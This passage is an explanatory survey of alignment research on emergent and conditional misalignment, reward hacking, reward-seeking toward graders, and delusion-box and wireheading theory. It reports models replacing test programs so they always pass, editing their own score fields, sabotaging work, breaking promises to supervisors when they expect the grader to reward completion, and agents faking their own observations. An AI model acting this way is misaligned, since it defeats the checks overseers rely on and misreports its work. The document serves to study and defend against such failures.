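Real training sets would rarely contain only bad examples. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's team found that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data to cause emergent misalignment, and that a little further training on good examples notably reduced it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can pass the standard questions after such treatment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of their training data.

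In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes contained neither fish nor poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked for help with boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead. The model had learned to restrict the bad behaviour to contexts involving fish and the sea, but within those contexts the behaviour extended well beyond recipes.

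Other mixtures and orders of training produced the same pattern at very different rates:

| Fine-tuning | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
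| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Similar talk of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The second row shows that the 75% threshold depends on which questions the tester asks, since GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions even with 90% insecure code. The third row is more encouraging because the later training on ordinary chats had removed most of the problem. The cue made misaligned answers about ten times as common, but they were still fewer than one in 200. The last row qualifies the earlier finding that educational requests prevent emergent misalignment, although the rate in that experiment was only 0.3% when GPT-4o was used instead of GPT-4.1.

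Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour appropriate. If the prompt already asks for an evil assistant, training is less likely to make the model evil in general. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers when it received innocent instructions, such as one to be a direct and honest assistant. The original model and one trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers under the same instructions.

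Prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could also trigger the behavior. One data set led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format, and without inoculation the model gave his name as its own 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated it by training it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models trained this way rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction. They did so almost every time when given the training instruction, and at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.

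These methods reduce misbehaviour overall. Inoculation also left less conditional misalignment when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. In one test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers, and 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's. But a developer who tests a model only on ordinary questions cannot rule out harmful behaviour that depends on an untested cue.

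### Training that selects between existing behaviours

Conditional misalignment suggests that a language model can contain several ways of behaving and that training changes which one it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a simple mathematical version of this idea. A model with $N$ fixed policies responds to a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ with probability

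$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the chance that the model uses policy $i$, and training can change only the numbers $\eta_i$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, the model as a whole earns $J = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Following the gradient of $J$ changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

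$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Policies that earn more than the current average gain weight. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in the long run, every policy with less than the highest reward disappears. They also prove that if two policies both earn the highest reward, $r^*$, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. This follows from the rate at which their log-ratio changes:

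$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - J)$$

Suppose a language model is helpful everywhere with probability 0.2, helpful only on tasks that look like training with probability 0.3, and never helpful with probability 0.5. The first two policies earn a reward of 1 in training and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The log-ratio of the second policy to the first then grows at a rate of (0.3 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. Training widens the second policy's lead even though both earn the same reward. Under this model of training, what the system learned before the rewards began determines which of the equally rewarded policies is favoured.

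The researchers then built language models that behaved this way by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on multiple-choice science questions that began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half the examples, the answer began "I am Alice" and was correct for label A but a refusal for label B. In the other half, it began "I am Bob" and was a refusal for label A but correct for label B. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

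The model then underwent reinforcement learning on questions with label A, with rewards only for correct answers. It learned to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. Replacing the labels with two different sets of reading and science questions did not prevent the failure.

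Another experiment used questions labeled with years from 2024 to 2027. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training the model on questions from 2025 and then 2026 made it answer questions from those years, but its accuracy on 2027 questions remained zero. Regularly training a deployed model on recent tasks might therefore not keep it reliable.

The reward was correct in all these experiments, and the model could still do the task it refused, so the failures are closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking. However, the researchers planted the policies and never included one that answered under every label, so reinforcement learning could not select such a policy, and the reward did not favour creating one. The experiments show that training can work by selection when the alternatives already exist, but not that ordinary pretraining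 produces alternatives like these. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs that may not resemble natural failures.

### When reward hacking spreads

In the insecure-code experiments, the researchers wrote the bad examples. A model can also learn bad behaviour without such examples, by finding a way to cheat during reinforcement learning. In coding tasks, for instance, a program usually runs tests on the model's code and rewards the model if they pass. The model may discover how to make the tests report success without solving the problem.

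MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding tasks from the company's own model training. They first taught a model about possible cheats by fine-tuning it on invented articles, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the results, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports that the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Preventing the cheating helped, as did varied safety training and inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues note that some misalignment remained in particular contexts after safety training.

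Attempts to reproduce this with open models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but they learned to use them anyway. In another, the models were taught about the loopholes through about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then learned to use the loopholes, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

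The researchers measured misalignment as the average rate of misaligned behavior across six tests. In the version with invented documents, one run of the smaller Olmo model scored 12.8%, among the highest in the study. But that run scored 65% on one test, Frame Colleague, and averaged 2.4% on the other five. For two of the four models, the documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Part of the effect may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

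Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes the models had to find themselves. Both came to cheat often. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. Yet their scores on the misalignment tests from the Anthropic study stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training. Forbidding the models to cheat while rewarding them for it did not make them misaligned either.

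Fine-tuning on insecure code did make the two models broadly misaligned, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned reward hacking as a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They suggest that invented documents could encourage a broader change by presenting reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. These studies show that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment, but not that it usually does.

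A language model that learns one way to cheat can start cheating in other ways without a broader change in character. Pin-Yu Chen's team, which presented its work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, the models found loopholes in nearly every case without being told to look for them. Learning one exploit generally helped a model use or discover others, and a second model trained on the first one's outputs also learned to exploit loopholes. The article gives no figures for these effects.

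IBM Research attributes the failures to flawed training environments and contrasts them with ordinary reward hacking, but the four games differ in this respect:

| Game | What the models learned | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles | To behave safely only in the style that suggested a test | The training data linked safety to style |
| Marking their own answers, with rare audits | To claim that every answer was correct | The reward usually believed the claim |
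| Summarising, with rewards for overlapping words | To repeat words at the expense of quality | The reward measured the wrong thing |
| Submitting code in a file with a score field | To change the score | The environment let the model edit its own reward |

Only the first resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the models could learn the wrong rule from a link between style and safety. The others are reward hacking, because the model's cheating earned rewards the designer did not intend.

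### Training on good behaviour

A narrow good example might teach a broad lesson if a narrow bad one can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations to test each trait in twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user plans a risky equipment update, and a good answer proposes doing it in stages.

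The researchers gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One received OpenAI's standard training data, while the other had 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. The researchers then compared the two on 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

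Some of the evaluations covered the same fields as the training conversations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained another model with only health conversations in the 5% and evaluated it on subjects other than health. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, and 14 of these gains were statistically significant. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, the rise from 0.840 to 0.877 could have been chance. A model trained without health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

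In a June 2026 blog post with the same title, Jagadeesh and colleagues describe attempts to undo the training. Prompts that asked for harmful behaviour had less effect on the model trained on the new conversations, though it remained just as responsive to requests for helpful health advice. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The comparison model's scores on evaluations unrelated to health then fell severely, while their model's fell much less. They acknowledge that this difference might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits, because the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning.

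The main comparison is similarly ambiguous, because the 5% changed both the conversations and what earned a reward in them. Separating the two effects would require another model trained on the same conversations with ordinary rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores across OpenAI's models to look for a common trait behind all the evaluations. Scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.11. This was more than chance would produce, but far too weak to show that one general quality of "alignment" determines all the scores.

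It is also unclear whether the model became more honest or better at recognising what the graders of alignment evaluations want. Either change would raise its scores, but the two would lead to different behaviour when nobody was grading.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test for this second possibility. They use "grader" to mean whatever process scores or monitors a model's outputs, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model noticed the text and answered 4.

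Højmark's team used synthetic document fine-tuning to change a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers. Telling the model directly is an unreliable test, because it may disbelieve the statement or suspect a trap. The team trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite content. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences.

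The measure, which the researchers define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is the difference between the two copies. If $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority, then

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The comparison rules out some other explanations. If merely mentioning list comprehensions in the documents made the model use them more often, both copies would do so and the gap would be zero. The documents also give users and the grader opposite preferences, because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants.

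Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that the training increased the grader's influence in particular.

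They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set stated the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
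|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the early version break its promises much less often than before. The researchers suspect that any document about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest. The late version kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it would have looked trustworthy in an evaluation under those conditions.

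To validate the method, the team trained three models to favour a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the favoured authority in every case. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The one based on GPT-OSS-120b had a gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

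Yudelson and Ivanov trained reward hackers from the same two base models but found no general drive to seek reward. The results may differ because Højmark's documents describe what the grader rewards, so a model only has to comply. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often had to work this out by exploring, and they rarely explored much.

The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaves. The upward trend also appeared only in some of the evaluations. Still, the experiments changed what the model believed about its reward while keeping the task the same. Langosco's team could not do this in the CoinRun experiments, where they could change the level but not the agent's beliefs about its reward.

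Reward-seeking can arise even when every reward is correct. It is then a form of goal misgeneralisation, with the grader's approval as the proxy for the intended goal. It is harder to correct than the CoinRun agents' preference for the end of the level, which earned nothing once the coin was elsewhere. The grader produces the reward, so a model that seeks the grader's approval earns the reward on any task where it predicts the grader correctly, and more varied training tasks do not penalise it. Faulty rewards can also teach a model to seek reward, because reward-seeking earns more than doing what the developers intended when the grader makes mistakes.

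Training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their graders want, without special prompting. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30% to 32% of the transcripts from two versions of o3 on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them, so its written reasoning does not always show their influence.

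To predict what a reward-seeking model will do, we need to know what it believes about its grader, and those beliefs may be wrong. Prediction is hardest when there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval such a model seeks is then undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. A model that seeks approval only as a means to another end would also have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect that end.

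## Utility functions defined on a learned model of the world

A reward-seeking language model tries to work out what its grader will approve. An agent that controlled its own inputs could bypass the grader and give itself the input that signals approval. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would do this, and Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions in response. In this work, a utility function $u(h)$ serves as the reward function, but its input is the agent's whole history $h$ of actions and observations.

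### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents are theoretical planners with no limit on computing power. Each agent considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, assigns each program a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility.

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step the outside world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$, and the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent chooses $d_t$ as part of its action. The cleaning robot's towel is a crude delusion box that can only make observations black, whereas Ring and Orseau's box can produce any observation.

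Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility:

| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal, worth more the sooner they come | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to show itself a predictable sequence |
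| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently, because the box hides the outside world |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not know at first whether a delusion box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns more than $P$ per step on average. Not using it earns less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when

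$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The agent has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sure enough.

A lower $P$ is enough for the goal-seeking agent to use the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box, but the box can display it in three, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. To do so, it has to replace the observations that would tell it about the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward alone and still see everything else.

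Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In one simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. The box supplies the full reward for as long as the agent's program survives, so the agent only has to protect its code. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and call most of them "statements" rather than theorems.

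They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard objected that the agent's utility function is very specialised. A designer who wants clean offices cannot express that aim as a desire for surprising observations. He looked for a construction that would work with goals the designer chooses.

### Hibbard's construction

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief rather than from what he could see. An artificial agent could do the same in three steps.

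It first learns a model of its environment. The candidate models are programs with some random steps, which produce observations in response to actions. If $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the agent's history, the agent picks the program

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q\ P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$$

Here $|q|$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior probability $\rho(q)$, so a longer program is chosen only if it explains the history well enough to make up for its lower prior. Until step $M$, the agent follows a training utility function that gets it to explore and learn. It then switches to its mature utility function, which contains the designer's goal. The designer can fix $M$ in advance or let the agent switch once its predictions are accurate enough.

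The agent then has to identify what its goal refers to in its model. The designer cannot name a variable in a model the agent has not learned yet, so the mature utility function starts out as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". An algorithm matches this specification, which might include text, pictures or recordings, to a structure in the learned model. Hibbard assumes such an algorithm is available and does not say how it would work.

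Finally, the agent computes utility. Because the model has random steps and the agent sees only part of what happens, many sequences $z$ of internal states could fit the same history. The specification gives each one a score $u_q(h, z)$, and the agent averages the scores:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

With a score of 1 for a clean room and 0 otherwise, this formula gives the cleaning robot's room objective.

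The history $h$ has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. A robot's camera image goes black both when the robot puts a towel over the lens and when someone turns off the lights, and without a record of its actions, the robot could not tell that it had covered the lens itself.

### A world with three bits

Hibbard demonstrates the construction in a world with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is true or false. They change according to these rules:

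$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \ \text{ with probability } 0.99, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". In the remaining 1% of steps, $s$ takes the opposite value. Between these random flips, the variables either repeat a cycle of seven configurations or all stay false.

The agent has two sensors, $o$ and $p$, and sets four variables, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. When $b$ is false, $o$ shows $s$ and $p$ shows $v$. When $b$ is true, the sensors show whatever the agent has put in $c$ and $d$, so setting $b$ to true switches on a delusion box. Nothing the agent does affects $s$, $r$ or $v$.

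The specification gives a utility of 1 when $a$ equals the environment variable that neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise. The equations show that this variable is $r$, but the agent has to discover that it exists. With the box off, the sensors follow a seven-step sequence, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes in the right place, so the environment must store the position in the sequence somewhere other than the sensors. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the correct rules reproduced the sequence.

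The agent's model contains a variable $r'$ that stands for $r$ and matches the specification. The agent's utility is the probability that $r'$ equals the value it gives $a$. It can always get 0.5 by guessing, and can do better only by knowing more about $r'$. With the box on, the sensors repeat what the agent wrote and reveal nothing about $s$ or $v$. The model predicts that the agent will then guess $r'$ less accurately, so plans that use the box have lower utility and the agent leaves it off.

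In a later version of the proof, in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) gives the accuracy as 99% with the box off and 50% with it on, but his equations imply a slightly larger difference. With the box off, the agent can be right every time, because $r$ equals the value $s$ had one step earlier, which the agent saw on its sensor. With the box on, its accuracy drops to 99% after one step, about 96% after seven steps and 72% after 70, and then approaches 50%, so even a brief delusion lowers its accuracy.

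In his second example, the agent can see a variable $s$ but has to predict it. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches $s$. With the box off, it is always right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. With the box permanently on, it averages 0.5.

If the designer had scored the sensor reading $o$ instead of $s$, the agent could switch on the box, write its own prediction into $o$, and earn 1 on every step. While the box is off, $o$ and $s$ have the same value, so ordinary use would not reveal which one the designer had chosen. Hibbard's agent can tell them apart because $o$ returns to its earlier value after a short delusion, which shows that another variable stored that value.

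### What the proof assumes

Hibbard explains the result by saying that agents with model-based utility functions need accurate estimates and therefore need to keep observing. This is right for his examples, where the agent has to match its action to a variable, but the cleaning robot's case is different. If the robot thinks the room is clean with probability 0.7, looking around may raise or lower that number, but the average over everything it might see is still 0.7. Covering the lens therefore doesn't raise the robot's expected score, and uncovering it does so only if the robot can act on what it sees, by cleaning up any dirt it finds.

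A model-based objective removes the reward for self-delusion but does not always give the agent a reason to keep observing its environment. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly. Even so, a robot that expected no benefit from further images might turn off its camera to save power.

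The proof also requires the agent to have learned the correct model. In the book, Hibbard argues that this becomes almost certain as the training period grows, but coincidences can mislead the agent. For example, the random flips of $s$ might happen to occur when $a$ was true, and the agent might conclude that $a$ causes them. A more harmful mistake would be to learn a model in which $r'$ always equals $c$ when the box is on. This model would predict a utility of 1 for using the box, because the agent could set $a$ and $c$ to the same value. The agent would then delude itself, and the proof would not have ruled this out.

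In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledges that an agent needs an accurate model and argues that without one it will fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Any agent that plans with a model has this problem. But when the objective also comes from the model, an error can affect both what the agent expects to happen and how it scores the result.

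The specification has to match exactly one variable, and small changes to the example break this condition. If an engineer adds a third sensor that shows $r$, the agent knows more about its world, but every variable is visible, so the specification matches nothing. Hibbard writes that the agent may then fail, or may keep learning in case a match appears. If the world contains a second hidden variable, the specification matches two, and he gives no rule for choosing between them, so the agent might accurately pursue the wrong one.

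Hibbard treats the specification as an assumption about the environment. He accepts that his method cannot work everywhere, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match it. In his example, the model has only a handful of variables, and a short phrase identifies one of them. Identifying the right variable in a large learned model is much harder, and the essay *The Pointers Problem* describes this as the conceptually difficult part of specifying values.

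The guarantee doesn't apply before step $M$, while the agent is still following its training utility function. Hibbard suggests this could be the knowledge-seeking function, but he warns in the same book that knowledge-seeking agents may take harmful actions that their designers did not intend. He therefore proposes separating learning from acting. A first system would only observe, building its model from the interactions of many limited assistants, each talking to one person. A second system could then use the finished model to act. But real agents would probably have to keep learning after they start work, and the variable that matches the specification could change as the model does.

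An agent might also rewrite its utility function to favor delusion. Hibbard proves that the agent will not do so if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function, which gives it no reason to prefer a future self with other aims.

This stability also preserves mistakes in the utility function. An early model is approximate, and so is the utility function computed from it, so the designer wants the agent to recompute the function as the model improves. But an agent that maximises its current utility function may calculate that it would get more utility, by that function, if it removed the updates. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Later chapters of his book discuss designs that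 might avoid it.

The evidence for Hibbard's approach is two small worlds and the proof for one of them, and he says it does not cover a broad class of agents. But the approach allows a kind of forecast that the CoinRun experiments did not. Someone who knows that the agent has the correct model and a uniquely matching specification can predict that it will leave the box off, without having watched it near one. To know that those conditions hold in a large system, the forecaster would have to inspect the learned model.

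### Where the evaluation happens and what it evaluates

Hibbard changed what the utility function scores. Another way to discourage an agent from tampering with its reward is to change where the scoring happens. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that hold a set of possible utility functions, learn how probable each one is, and use them to judge future plans. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares such agents with ones that maximise a reward signal, and then asks how to give either kind a goal about the outside world. His example is an agent that should learn to build bridges:

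| Arrangement | What no longer pays | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent predicts and maximises a reward that arrives as an observation | Nothing | It seizes the source of the reward or falsifies the signal |
| The agent's current utility function scores predicted observations | Seizing the source of the reward | It plays a video of bridge-building in front of its camera |
| The agent's current utility function scores predicted states of its world model | Staging observations | It has the wrong idea of what a bridge is, or a model with errors |

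Demski calls it the easy problem of wireheading when an agent seizes control of its reward signal. Wireheading is named after experiments in which rats neglected to eat so that they could stimulate their own brains through a wire. Demski and Garrabrant note that designers can try many defences, such as building the source of the reward into the agent as a black box that punishes any attempt to modify it. An agent that understands this arrangement still has a reason to take control of the box. Scoring plans with the current utility function removes this reason, as it does with the reward button.

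A utility function that refers to human preferences still faces what Demski calls the hard problem. The designer has to define how much a person likes a plan, and the agent can usually influence whatever the definition refers to. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of it. An agent could correctly locate value in human preferences and then hand out the drug, because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. A model-based objective doesn't prevent this, since the preferences really would change and an accurate model would reflect that.

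Demski also mentions agents that choose each action by predicting whether a person would approve of it, without planning for approval over time. They avoid the hard problem because a person's judgement replaces long-range planning. However, the designer must trust the agent's learned model of that judgement, and such agents may be less capable than ones that plan ahead.

The simplest way to specify a goal about the outside world, such as building a bridge, is to train a classifier on images that do and do not show a newly built bridge. An agent that seeks a high score from the classifier can hold a screen showing a bridge in front of the camera. Developers can add images of screens as negative examples, but they cannot think of every trick in advance, and the rest of the agent keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

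Demski's alternative, model-utility learning, resembles Hibbard's construction but replaces the written specification with examples. The agent learns a world model purely by prediction. Separately, it learns a classifier that decides whether the model's state contains a properly built bridge. If the agent later thinks of a trick that no example covered, it should reject the trick because it builds no bridge. When the model changes, developers can retrain the classifier on the original examples, which is one way to carry a goal over to a new ontology.

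The labelled examples create a new ambiguity because the labelling was itself a physical event, which a good world model can represent. The classifier might therefore learn that "building a bridge" means any situation that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system. That rule fits the examples at least as well as the intended one, and it fits better wherever someone mislabelled an example. An agent that learned it might try to influence the records and labels instead of building a bridge.

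More examples cannot correct this, because any new example also comes with a label. A picture of a screen was a useful negative example for the image classifier, but here the developers would need an example labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge. The problem is a version of goal misgeneralisation in which the label is the proxy. Unlike the coin's position in CoinRun, the label cannot vary independently of the intended goal in the training data.

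Demski suggests having people judge the agent's hypotheses about the goal as well. For example, they might classify imaginary worlds in which somebody builds a bridge and nobody is there to label it. Only the intended rule counts such a world as a success, so their answers could distinguish it from the rule about labels. He is not sure exactly how this should work, and it requires the agent to describe the states of its learned model in terms that people understand.

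## Finding the right variable in the model, and keeping it when the model changes

Hibbard left open how to match a designer's specification to a variable in the learned model. A large network has millions of unlabelled quantities, and further training can change what each represents.

### Values that refer to someone else's model

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes the difficulty using an idealised person. She is a Bayesian agent whose world model is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Most of these variables are latent, such as those for trees, cars and other people's moods. Her utility $u$ depends mostly on the latent variables, and she chooses the action $a$ that maximises

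$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(a)\right]$$

where $X$ stands for all the variables in her graph and $do(a)$ means that she takes action $a$.

An AI system with a different world model has to serve her. It can observe her behaviour and perhaps her brain, but not her graph. To adopt her goals, it needs to know which functions of which variables in its own model correspond to the inputs of $u$. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because her latent variables feel to her like pointers to real things.

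She wants other people to be happy, not just to believe that they are, so the AI should not aim for her estimate of $u$. But the true value of $u$ may be undefined outside her model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that used this person's model would make bad predictions, and one with a better model might have no variable for ghosts. A concept like "tree" is less troublesome because it refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

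Asking the person what she wants has its own problems. If the AI shows her pictures of possible worlds, she may not notice that a genocide is taking place in one of them. If she gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures show mass graves, the AI may conclude that she wants mass graves kept out of the news. She could rank the AI's actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into her model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's.

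### Two models with the same predictions

A made-up example shows why matching someone's observations does not identify the variable she cares about. An owner judges a room from two photos taken by different cameras. In her causal graph, the state of the room, $D$, causes what both photos show:

$$X_1 \leftarrow D \rightarrow X_2$$

The room is clean half the time, and each photo is right with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The photos therefore both show a clean room 41% of the time, both show a dirty room 41% of the time, and disagree 18% of the time.

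A robot might instead learn the graph $X_1 \rightarrow X_2$, in which the first photo shows a clean room half the time and the second agrees with it with probability 0.82. This graph makes the same predictions, so no number of further photo pairs could show that it is wrong. An equivalent graph can be built in the same way for every action the robot can take, as long as the second photo may also depend on the action. But the robot's graph has no variable for the room. The closest variable is the content of the first photo, and a robot whose objective was defined on that variable would fully achieve it by holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the first camera.

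The owner's behaviour may not identify the variable either. Suppose she pays the robot whenever the photos convince her that the room is clean. "She values a clean room" and "she values photos that suggest a clean room" predict the same payments. Watching her refuse to fake the photos would distinguish them, if she ever faced that choice. But as Wentworth points out, a person's choices cannot show how much she values things she cannot affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

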